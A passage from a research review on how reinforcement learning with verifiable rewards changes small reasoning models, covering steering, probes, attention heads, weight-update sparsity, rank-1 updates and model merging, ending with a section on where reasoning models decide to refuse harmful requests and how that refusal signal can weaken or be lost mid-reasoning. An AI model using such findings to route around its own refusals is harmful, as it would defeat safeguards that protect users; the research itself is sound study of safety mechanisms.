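| Steered, strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At the best steering strength, strict accuracy almost quadrupled because the model formatted far more of its answers. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy (0.333) multiplied by the tag rate (0.600), which gives 0.200, close to the measured 0.192. Lenient accuracy rose by only 0.058, and the confidence intervals overlap (0.203 to 0.361 before steering, 0.255 to 0.422 after). The intervals imply a test of about 120 problems, so the rise amounts to about seven more correct answers.

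The paper doesn't show how it calculated the 80% recovery. On strict accuracy, the steered model did slightly better than the trained one, which would be a recovery of 114%. In either case, most of the recovered gain comes from answers that the grader can now find. Reinforcement learning itself did little more in this run, raising lenient accuracy by only 0.033, so this experiment doesn't test whether steering would recover a large improvement in reasoning.

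A different set of features did affect the arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by at most 0.008. But activating the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only 0.06 of the gain of about 0.34 from training. These features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the original. Perhaps a model has to keep recomputing them from its own work, which a fixed intervention can't do.

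### The 29 problems and the longer run

To test whether reinforcement learning had made new problems solvable, Du's team switched to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but solved after training. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its answers were correct.

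This supports the view that training made existing solutions more reliable, at least for these grade-school problems, which the base model already solved in almost a quarter of its attempts. But if reinforcement learning adds new abilities, they are more likely to show up on problems the base model almost never solves.

The longer run gave a different result. The first run had levelled off because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was shrinking on a planned schedule. When the team continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the original model in the same comparison. The tag rate reached 0.983, so nearly every correct answer now also counted under strict grading.

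Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They didn't test whether the original model could have solved the additional problems with more attempts, so the gain could still come from ability it already had. Still, researchers who stopped after the first 600 steps would have missed this gain and concluded that reinforcement learning taught this model little besides formatting.

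### Strategy in tic-tac-toe

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small models with GRPO to choose the best move in tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can work out every best move. The trained models chose a best move 27% to 76% of the time. The untrained models did so 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, even when forced to use the required format, so formatting can't explain the gains.

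The researchers then probed the activations for information about the game. At the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, probes perfectly identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, both before and after training. Probes for the strategic situation, such as whether the player had a guaranteed win or needed to block, had an AUROC of 0.686 before training and 0.684 after. More flexible probes scored slightly higher, but their scores did not improve after training either.

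The prominence of each kind of information did change. In a two-dimensional map of the SAE features, positions became much more clearly separated by stage of the game, while strategic situations stayed scattered. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models improved by relying more on information in the prompt and did not develop higher-level strategy. The models' play offers some support, because on rotated or mirrored versions of the same position they chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time.

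However, the probes read the last token of the prompt, before the models wrote out their reasoning. A trained model could work out while writing that it needed to block, and the probes would miss it, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge. Their result is good evidence that training didn't add strategic information to the model's first reading of the board, but weaker evidence that the model never uses any.

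They also tested where the model settles on a move. They took 100 pairs of similar positions with different best moves and replaced the activations at the answer with those from the paired position. At layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other position's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated position. The same replacement had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21, even though the map had changed most in the middle layers.

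### Attention heads that come and go

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) tracked attention heads instead of features. They estimated how much each connection between components affects the model's output, and kept the strongest connections as a circuit. They call a head "emergent" if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's. Such a head already exists in the base model, but its estimated influence there is too small for it to be included in the circuit.

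Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, and extracted a circuit every 100 steps. Under supervised fine-tuning, many attention heads emerged, about half of them in the first 100 steps, and most remained to the end. Under GRPO, fewer emerged, and they came and went as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training adds heads and drops those that don't help. However, the link to the reward is only a correlation, and heads near the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit could drift in and out without any such search.

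The contrast was also weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO activated many more heads after step 500, in a pattern more like the one seen in fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that models weaker at mathematics need broader changes, so the Qwen result may depend on how capable the base model already was.

Switching off emergent heads had mixed effects. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, switching off 5 to 10 of them lowered the AIME 2025 score from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, a similar intervention raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%, a gain of four problems out of 30. This suggests that emergent heads aren't always necessary for good reasoning.

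The method may also pick up writing style, because the researchers found the reasoning model's circuit by contrasting openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" with the base model's more formal ones. Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning changes this style a great deal, and GRPO on a base model may change it less. Some of the difference in the number of heads could therefore reflect how much each training method changed the model's opening words.

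### What small models and short runs can tell us

Small models let researchers save many checkpoints, repeat a run with another algorithm and inspect every layer. They are good for finding errors in how we measure progress. Du's team needed only a 1.5-billion-parameter model to show that a large rise in accuracy can come mostly from the model's use of answer tags. The same measurement error is possible with models of any size.

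They are much less useful for setting limits on what reinforcement learning can do. In the far larger R1-Zero, "Wait" became common only after step 8,000. Anyone who had tracked that model's features for just the first 600 steps would have missed the behaviour that most research on reasoning models tries to explain. (Steps aren't directly comparable between projects, because each uses a different number of sampled answers per step.)

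The starting model also matters. Du's main model was already instruction-tuned, and the team found that models tuned for mathematics improved little under lenient grading, while the mathematics base model gained 0.10 to 0.15. A short run on a tuned model has little to change except the format. The 170-step run on the largest Qwen3 model isn't a close match either, because that model had already learned to write long chains of thought.

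Causal tests are also harder on larger models. Du's team found similar formatting features at 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their attempts to remove features from those models were inconclusive. Yue's pass@k results extend to 32 billion parameters but concern only the models' answers. To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers would need to follow one larger model through a long training run, record its activations while it reasons, and check whether its base model can solve the newly solved problems when sampled thousands of times.

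## Comparing weights before and after reinforcement learning

The features and attention heads in the last section changed because training changed the model's weights. Anyone with copies of a model from before and after training can compare those weights one by one. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for ten models and seven reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. They measured update sparsity, the share of stored weights that are the same before and after training.

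Update sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, ranged from 68.5% to 96.0%, which the team summarises as a change to only 5% to 30% of the weights. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the base model's weights were unchanged after thousands of training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged in three comparison models.

Only four of the ten models learned from answers they sampled during training, as in RLVR. The other six learned from fixed collections of answers, with methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one.

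The team then tested whether the unchanged weights mattered to training. They trained a model normally, noted which weights had changed, and retrained from the same starting point with all the other weights frozen. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. With PRIME, the retrained model solved 72.2% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 69.8% for the normally trained model. With DPO, the retrained model averaged 41.9% over five tests, compared with 40.3%.

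The restricted runs also ended with nearly the same weights as the normal ones, matching on 94.0% of them for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. But most of that agreement is automatic, because the normal run had barely moved the weights that the restricted run froze. If the frozen weights make up 80% of the model, a 94% match means the two runs agree on only about 70% of the weights that were trained. The test also needs a finished run to identify which weights to train, so it doesn't show that anyone could pick them in advance.

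Different runs tended to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. If the two sets of changed weights were unrelated, 36.7% of the weights changed in one run would also have changed in the other, but the actual overlap was about 60.5%. A harder test compared a DPO run with a PRIME run that started from the same model but used different data and seeds. The PRIME run changed 23.0% of all the weights, but 59.1% of those that the DPO run had changed.

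Mukherjee and colleagues trace the sparsity mainly to the source of the training text. A model needs only small adjustments when it trains on answers it already finds likely. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had little effect on sparsity, which was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

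Reinforcement learning may never change most of a model's weights. In a PRIME run with 21 saved checkpoints, 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed but later returned to their original values, and 20% ended up different. That conclusion depends on what counts as a change.

### Updates too small to store

Most language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. It has 128 values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. Rounding erases any update that moves a weight less than halfway to the neighbouring value, so a stored weight w changes only if the update is larger than roughly |w| ÷ 256.

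Suppose a weight is 0.015625 and each training step adds 0.000003, a typical amount in reinforcement learning. The next value that bfloat16 can store is 0.015747, and the halfway point is about 0.015686. Training software usually keeps a second copy of each weight in a more precise 32-bit format, where the small steps add up:

| Steps taken | 32-bit copy | bfloat16 copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015625 | 0.015625 |
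| 1 | 0.015628 | 0.015625 |
| 20 | 0.015685 | 0.015625 |
| 21 | 0.015688 | **0.015747** |

The bfloat16 copy stays the same for 20 steps and then jumps by about twice as much as the 32-bit copy has moved. Moving towards zero would take only 11 steps, because this weight is a power of two and the gaps between bfloat16 values are half as wide just below it. Without the 32-bit copy, rounding would discard every step, so the weight would never change.

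Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the gradients separately from the stored weights. A weight's gradient indicates in which direction and how strongly training should adjust it. They trained five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on MATH problems for 400 steps of GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, but about 99% of the stored weights stayed the same because the adjustments were too small to register in the bfloat16 format.

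The size of the weights explains most of this. Adam, the usual training optimiser, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a step is about as large as the learning rate whatever the gradient's size. At a learning rate of 0.000003, only weights with a magnitude below about 0.00077 (256 × 0.000003) are likely to change in a single step. In the five models, about 95% to 98% of the weights were larger than that.

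Over a whole run, a weight can still end up where it started if its steps keep changing direction. In the example, 400 steps in the same direction would move the weight by 0.0012, far past the rounding threshold. If the direction varied at random, the weight would typically end up only about 20 steps (the square root of 400) from where it started. That is a distance of 0.00006, almost exactly the threshold.

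These results weaken the case that training leaves most weights untouched. Comparing bfloat16 checkpoints can't distinguish a weight that had no updates from one that had many small ones. Miahi and Belilovsky report that Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

Rounding affects the models themselves as well as the measurement, because models usually run in bfloat16 too. A released model therefore does differ from its starting point in only some of its weights. Miahi and Belilovsky used this to keep copies of a model on different computers up to date. They sent only the values that had changed, which cut the amount of data more than a hundredfold and still reproduced the weights exactly.

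Measured sparsity also depends on the tolerance used to decide whether a weight has changed. Mukherjee's team treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This missed some changes to weights below about 0.002, where bfloat16 can store smaller differences. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, sparsity fell from 96.0% to 71.8% in one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in another. It hardly changed in DeepSeek's GRPO-trained mathematics model (68.5% to 68.1%), and the team doesn't report a figure for R1-Zero at the stricter tolerance.

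### The Three-Gate account

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison, counting a weight as unchanged only if its stored bits were identical. In 12 models trained with RLVR, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in three models after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows some of these models.

| Starting model | Trained model | Training | Unchanged weights |
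|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | Supervised | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | GRPO | 68.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | GRPO | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | GRPO | 91.7% |

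The lowest sparsity figures for RLVR, 36.3% and 38.4%, came from two versions of ProRL, a project on prolonged training. Sparsity also fell during Mukherjee's PRIME run, though it seemed to level off near 80%. High sparsity after a short run may therefore decline with further training.

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is also partly due to learning rates. Developers typically use higher rates for supervised fine-tuning, so more of its steps are large enough to change the weights after rounding.

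Zhu and colleagues explain the sparsity by three constraints, which they call gates:

1. RLVR reweights answers that the model itself has produced, so each step changes the model's outputs only slightly. This limits how far the weights can move.
2. The structure of the pretrained weights determines where the change goes. It avoids the directions to which the outputs are most sensitive and collects in less sensitive ones.
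3. Rounding hides the smallest changes, so a mild preference for some weights looks like an all-or-nothing choice.

The first constraint has a mathematical form. Let K be the largest allowed divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after a step, and let μ be the sensitivity of the outputs in the least sensitive direction that the step uses. For small steps:

size of the weight change ≤ √(2K ÷ μ)

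With K = 0.0002 and μ = 4, the weights can move by at most 0.01. If μ is 100 times smaller, they can move ten times as far. Large networks probably have many directions that hardly affect the outputs, so this limit may be very loose.

To study the second constraint, the team used singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices in order of size. The largest ones define the matrix's principal directions. RLVR barely rotated these directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. But a theorem in the paper implies that any small update will rotate them only a little, so the contrast may partly reflect how far each method moved the weights. The team matched one pair of models by mathematics score, which doesn't guarantee that their updates were the same size.

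They also compared five RLVR models that had started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For each pair, they divided the number of positions that both runs had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In one attention matrix in the 13th layer, this ratio averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. If two runs each change 60% of positions at random, both will change 36% and at least one will change 84%, which gives 0.43. A ratio of 0.58 means that both change about 44%, only about 8 percentage points more than by chance. The changes also formed stripes along particular rows and columns, which random scatter would not produce.

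Two experiments test the explanation. In one, the team raised the learning rate so that more steps would exceed the rounding threshold, and most of the sparsity disappeared. In the other, they rearranged two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training. They rotated one attention matrix and adjusted another to compensate, which changed individual weights but left the model's outputs exactly the same. For example, a rotation can turn the weights (5, 0) into (3, 4). In one layer, they also shuffled the order of the attention heads. The overlap with a normal run fell to chance in the rearranged layers and stayed high in the others.

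The rotation test shows that the overlap between runs depends on the starting weights, but it doesn't establish that the changes avoid sensitive directions, because rotation also alters which positions hold small weights. Small weights change most easily in bfloat16, so two runs from the same model will tend to change the same ones anyway. The changed positions included more small weights than expected by chance, and fewer of the weights that contribute most to the principal directions. Rounding alone could cause both patterns, since the weights that contribute most are probably large.

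Restricting the training gives more direct evidence. When the team trained only the half of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's weights that contribute most to the principal directions, the model's outputs moved away from those of the starting model more slowly than under any other restriction they tried. They also trained the other half plus the small weights in the first half, about 70% of all weights, and this run closely followed normal training and reached similar accuracy. Adapters built around the principal directions were not clearly better than ordinary ones and often collapsed at higher learning rates. Repeating the restricted runs in 32-bit format would show how much of the difference comes from rounding.

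### Rank-1 updates

Some researchers look for a simple pattern in the whole update instead of counting changed weights. Several papers from 2026 call RLVR updates "rank-1", but they use the term for two different things.

Researchers compare the weights in two ways. The first looks at the update matrix, which is the difference between a weight matrix before and after training. SVD splits this matrix into rank-1 pieces, which have the same form as the small adapters described earlier, and researchers examine the largest piece. The second looks at the training path. Researchers flatten the update at each checkpoint into one long list of numbers and check whether all the lists point in the same direction.

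A training path can be rank-1 even when the update matrix isn't. For example, if the updates after one, two and three steps are 1, 2 and 3 times the identity matrix, the checkpoints lie on a straight line, but each update is sparse and has the highest possible rank. Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that real update matrices reach over 99% of the maximum rank on average is therefore compatible with both sparsity and a straight path.

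In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen base models with GRPO for 500 steps and saved a checkpoint at every step. Changes along a single direction in each weight matrix accounted for most of the gain on MATH. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the distance along this direction grew almost linearly over training, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices (1 is a perfect fit). They also estimated the directions from the early steps alone, extrapolated along them to predict later weights, and tested the resulting models.

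| Model | Share of training observed | MATH before training | MATH, predicted model | MATH, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 48.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15% | 64.0% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 20% | 73.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% |

Much of the gain comes early. The smallest model's predicted checkpoint for step 100 already scored 67.8%, and extending the line to step 500 added only about four points.

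Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, concluded that many updates do not follow a straight line. They took the largest rank-1 component of the update matrix at each of ten checkpoints, fitted a line to these components and used it to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, R² was below zero, meaning that the line predicted the true values less accurately than their average would have.

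The two results don't necessarily conflict. Wei's team measured how well a line fits a run they had already seen, while Chen's team predicted new checkpoints and tracked a different quantity. R² can also be very low over a short stretch, where the true values barely change, even if the predictions are close. If the true values are 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 and the predictions are 10.3, 10.4 and 10.5, each prediction is only about 3% too high, but R² is −12.5. Errors that small might hardly affect the model's answers.

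Chen and colleagues trained a separate predictor that can follow curved paths, and reduced the training needed by about 37.5%. When Wei and colleagues replaced their straight line with a neural network, the predicted score at step 500 rose only from 71.6% to 72.1%, so curvature seems to have mattered little in that run.

Wei and colleagues regard everything outside the main direction as noise. Keeping five or ten directions lowered the predicted score from 71.6% to about 70.5%, but all their tests were mathematical. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, reduced the update matrices of five trained models to their largest rank-1 piece, then tested the models on general knowledge, instruction-following and safety. Across four of the models, 15 of the 16 scores fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. Most scores rose in the fifth, a Llama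 model whose training had included supervised fine-tuning.

This suggests that the smaller pieces do something useful outside mathematics. However, the largest piece makes up only a small part of the update, so Ye and colleagues scaled it up to the size of the whole, which may itself have damaged the model. The reduced version of Qwen2.5-7B-R1 scored 71.2% on a knowledge test, below the 74.6% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be its starting model. Losing what RLVR had added can't explain a score below the starting model's. Adding the largest piece at its original size would help separate the effect of enlarging it from the effect of removing the smaller pieces.

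Ye and colleagues also removed the smaller pieces every ten steps while training models on the countdown task. The models earned much less reward on the training problems but did only slightly worse on new ones. The team concludes that the smaller pieces partly fit the training problems in ways that don't generalise.

### The same positions, different directions

Two runs can change the same weights in different ways. Suppose one run adds (2, 1, 0, 0) to four weights and another adds (1, −2, 0, 0). Both change only the first two weights, so the positions they change overlap perfectly. But they move the second weight in opposite directions, and the cosine similarity of their updates is zero.

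Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found something similar in real models. They compared two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR, which had changed 14.3% of the weights in one and 23.3% in the other. If the two sets of changes were unrelated, they would overlap at about 3.3% of all positions, but they overlapped at 11.5%. The changes went in opposite directions at 5.6% of all positions, almost half of the shared ones, which is about what chance would predict. Within each layer, the two updates were nearly perpendicular.

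Agreement varies from pair to pair. DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, and DeepCoder, a programming model, both started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and had about 18% of positions in common. The direction differed at only about a tenth of these.

Wu and colleagues used the same fixed tolerance of 0.00001 as Mukherjee's team, so these counts leave out many small changes. That probably explains why they found 77.4% of DeepScaleR's weights unchanged, while Zhu and colleagues found 53.8%. Wu and colleagues also list a supervised model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and an RLVR model with 46.5%, so we can't tell how a model was trained from update sparsity alone.

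Conflicting directions matter when developers merge two models, for example by averaging their weights, in the hope of combining what each has learned. Wu and colleagues tested this on several pairs, including these four:

| Pair | Starting model's MATH score | Scores of the two models | Score after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, 7 billion parameters | 71.5% | 72.5% and 80.1% | **63.0%** |
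| Supervised, 7 billion | 71.5% | 71.5% and 45.5% | 71.9% |
| RLVR, 1.5 billion | 33.9% | 52.8% and 67.5% | 47.3% |
| Supervised, 1.5 billion | 33.9% | 40.8% and 57.2% | 45.3% |

Averaging the weights of the two larger RLVR models produced a model worse than either of them and worse than the model they both started from. The two updates probably interfered with each other, because if averaging had only weakened them, the score should have fallen between the starting model's and theirs. Averaging the two supervised models of the same size produced a model slightly better than the stronger of the two. But that stronger model had not improved on the starting model on MATH, so there was little improvement for averaging to undo.

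The contrast is weaker among the smaller models. The merged RLVR model scored below both of its parents, while the merged supervised model scored between its own parents but below their average.

Wu and colleagues blame the "sparsity curse", their term for sparse updates that lie far apart and combine badly. Sparsity may not be the main problem, since dense updates can also be perpendicular, and sparse updates to completely different weights need not conflict at any position. The team got better results by keeping only one update wherever two conflicted, the one from the model whose outputs were more sensitive to that weight. With further adjustments, this raised the merged 7-billion-parameter RLVR model to 70.8%, still slightly below the starting model.

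Each training path that Wei and colleagues predicted well came from a single run. Another run from the same starting model may follow an equally straight path in a different direction. Ye and colleagues found signs of this even on the same task. The update from a small trained adapter had almost no overall similarity to the largest component of a full run's update, although the two were more similar on the output side than on the input side.

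### Sparse updates and circuits

Mukherjee and colleagues found similar update sparsity in nearly every matrix of every layer, except for the weights that normalise activations, which hardly changed. Update sparsity therefore isn't evidence that reasoning depends on a small circuit. In a model the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a matrix that reads the residual stream calculates each output from 1,536 inputs. If 14% of its weights changed, as in R1-Zero, each output would depend on about 215 changed weights on average. Almost every attention head could then behave a little differently.

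The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to how much the model's computation has changed. A few altered weights could activate an existing mechanism, while thousands of small changes could cancel out. Du's team found that a handful of features accounted for most of the change in a model's activations, but each feature can depend on weights in many layers.

The rotation test is another reason for caution. In it, Zhu and colleagues changed which positions training would alter without changing the starting model's outputs. Many arrangements of weights can therefore perform the same computation, and which positions change during training depends partly on the arrangement the model happens to have.

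Sparse changes in weights are also different from sparse changes in text. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team replaced about 10% of a base model's tokens with an RLVR model's choices and matched the RLVR model's accuracy on AIME 2024. That result doesn't follow from sparse weight changes, because the models in this section's smaller experiments use nearly all their weights for every token. Changing one weight could therefore affect the whole text, while slight changes to every weight might matter only where two tokens were almost equally probable.

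Comparing weights could help researchers locate a circuit if they restored some of the changed weights to their old values and checked which behaviours disappeared. The test that froze the unchanged weights is the closest to this, but it let all the changed weights train and measured only answer accuracy. Undoing the changes one head or layer at a time in Open-Reasoner-Zero would show whether backtracking or self-verification depends on a small part of the changes.

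## Where reasoning models decide to refuse

Most of the experiments so far used mathematics problems, where the model looks for one correct answer. When a request is harmful, the model must decide whether to answer at all. A chat model, which responds without reasoning first, must decide this before its first word, because that word begins either a refusal or an answer.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a linear probe that reads the last token of the prompt. In all seven models, it predicted almost perfectly whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996. The wording of refusals is also similar, with 87 of 91 refusals by a Qwen2.5 model beginning "I'm sorry, but I".

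A reasoning model could decide to refuse while reading the request, at some point in its chain of thought, or as the chain ends. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for this decision in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

### Five chains and five answers per prompt

The team collected 1,946 prompts from five safety benchmarks, some clearly harmful and others borderline. For their first test they added 500 more borderline prompts, because gpt-oss-20b refused so many of the originals. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain, for up to 25 answers. A judge model then scored each answer without seeing the reasoning:

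compliance = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) ÷ 2

Refusal is rated 1 if the model declines and 0 if it doesn't, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore always gets an overall score of 0, and a detailed, convincing answer scores close to 1. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the four models in the study, though its scores for 200 answers were similar to those of GPT-4o-mini, the benchmark's usual judge.

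If a model decides whether to refuse before it starts reasoning, its answer shouldn't depend on which reasoning chain it writes. To test this, the researchers compared the standard deviation of scores across all answers to a prompt with the standard deviation among answers that follow a single chain. In their illustration, a prompt has two chains, and every answer scores 0 after the first and 1 after the second. The standard deviation is 0 within each chain but 0.5 across all the answers, because the chain completely determines the score.

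| Model | Average spread, all answers to a prompt | Average spread, answers after one chain | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

The chains for a given prompt differ only because the model samples its tokens at random, so a real reduction in spread means that the written reasoning affects the decision. But part of the reduction is automatic. Suppose a model refuses 24 times out of 25 and complies once by chance. The spread is 0.196 across all 25 answers but averages only 0.08 within chains, because four of the five chains contain only refusals. That is a 59% reduction even though the chains had no influence on the decision.

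The better evidence comes from prompts on which a model's answers were divided overall but nearly unanimous after each chain. If a model had an even chance of refusing each time, regardless of the chain, each of the five chains would lead to unanimous answers on only about one prompt in a million. The team found at least 32 prompts of roughly this kind for each model they examined further. For gpt-oss-20b, the reduction across all prompts is also much too large for stray answers to explain.

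On many other prompts, the model refused every time. This could mean that it decided before reasoning or that it reached the same decision in every chain of thought.

### Early and gradual decisions

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for where in the chain the decision forms by sampling ten continuations after each sentence of the reasoning, using 32 of the divided prompts for each of two models. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread of outcomes fell sharply near the start, often after the first sentence. Opening sentences with almost the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite decisions. The same openings had broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same teacher. In gpt-oss-20b, the spread narrowed more gradually.

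The researchers suggest that distillation may be responsible, because a model that imitates finished reasoning could learn the form of deliberation without its full function. Of the four models, only gpt-oss-20b had reinforcement learning of its own. But it also had explicit safety training, in which it practised reasoning about safety policies and received rewards from a judge that took safety into account. That training could instead explain the difference, since a model that has practised weighing a request against a policy might well take longer to decide, whether or not it had other reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave R1 some safety training too, but documents none for the distilled models.

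The two models also faced different prompts. Since gpt-oss-20b consistently refuses most clearly harmful requests, the prompts it refuses only some of the time tend to be ambiguous, and the paper's examples fit this. Ambiguous requests may take longer to judge. The paper also measures the decision's position as a share of the chain, so if gpt-oss-20b wrote shorter chains, a decision made after the same number of sentences would appear later. Running both models on the same ambiguous prompts and counting sentences would remove both problems.

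Other work suggests that distilled models decide early whether to refuse. *SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 30 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's responses to harmful requests. All 30 began by restating the request. In 26, the next sentence indicated whether the full response would be safe, either by raising a concern or by starting on the task.

The team then fine-tuned the same model on about 1,900 examples, roughly half of them harmful requests with reasoning about safety. After this training, the sentence following the restatement indicated the outcome in all 30 responses. Safety training by imitation therefore doesn't seem to make the decision more gradual, which is slight evidence that safety training alone doesn't explain the gpt-oss-20b result. However, the readers only judged what the sentence indicated and didn't resample it to measure its effect.

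Once reasoning turns harmful, it seldom recovers. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports on four models given 1,000 harmful prompts. Their reasoning usually stayed safe throughout, but when it became harmful, their answers tended to become more harmful too.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*, tried to prevent this in six models that reason about images and text. A separate safety model checked each reasoning step and inserted "Wait, think safely" if the step was unsafe. Corrections in the first one to three steps were usually enough to keep the rest of the response safe. A reminder that didn't mention safety, "Wait, think again", did not work. The experiment varied how long the corrections could continue but always allowed them from the first step, so it did not test whether starting them later would also work.

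*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers some evidence that gpt-oss-20b's decision to refuse can still change while it reasons. In tests with 7 harmless and 10 harmful requests, the content of the reasoning could change the decision in either direction. The samples are small, and the model's activations added little evidence, because they often shifted as much along random directions as along the refusal direction.

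### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found evidence of separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in Llama and Qwen chat models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting after the request.

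The model's mistakes were the most informative cases. Harmful requests that it answered resembled other harmful requests at the end of the request, but resembled accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The end of the request therefore seems to reflect harmfulness, and the end of the prompt the model's decision.

The team also asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, but strengthening the refusal direction generally did not, even though either could make the model refuse. This is better evidence than the grouping of activations because it shows that the two directions have different effects.

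*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order of events in Gemma-3-27B, a chat model. The study used a second model to describe Gemma's activations in plain language. The descriptions expressed concern about unsafe medical requests while Gemma was still reading them. The second model can add information or guesses that don't come from Gemma's activations, so its descriptions are less direct evidence than a probe.

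The separation between harmfulness and refusal is harder to measure in a reasoning model. In gpt-oss-20b, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from later in the text. The similarity was 0.98 when both came from the end of the request, and 0.49 within the chain of thought. The 0.98 is nearly guaranteed because the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts. The 0.16 may partly reflect the different positions, since activations change along the text for many reasons. Putting a version of the question about harm to gpt-oss-20b partway through its reasoning would be a clearer test.

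Yamaguchi and colleagues report that refusal is also harder to separate from other abilities in reasoning models than in chat models. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) conclude from one distilled model that refusal is encoded jointly in the activations and the written reasoning.

### Refusal signals that fade

If recognising harm and refusing are separate, a model could lose the intention to refuse somewhere between the request and the response. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a linear probe on the last layer to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers, using 256 examples, then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

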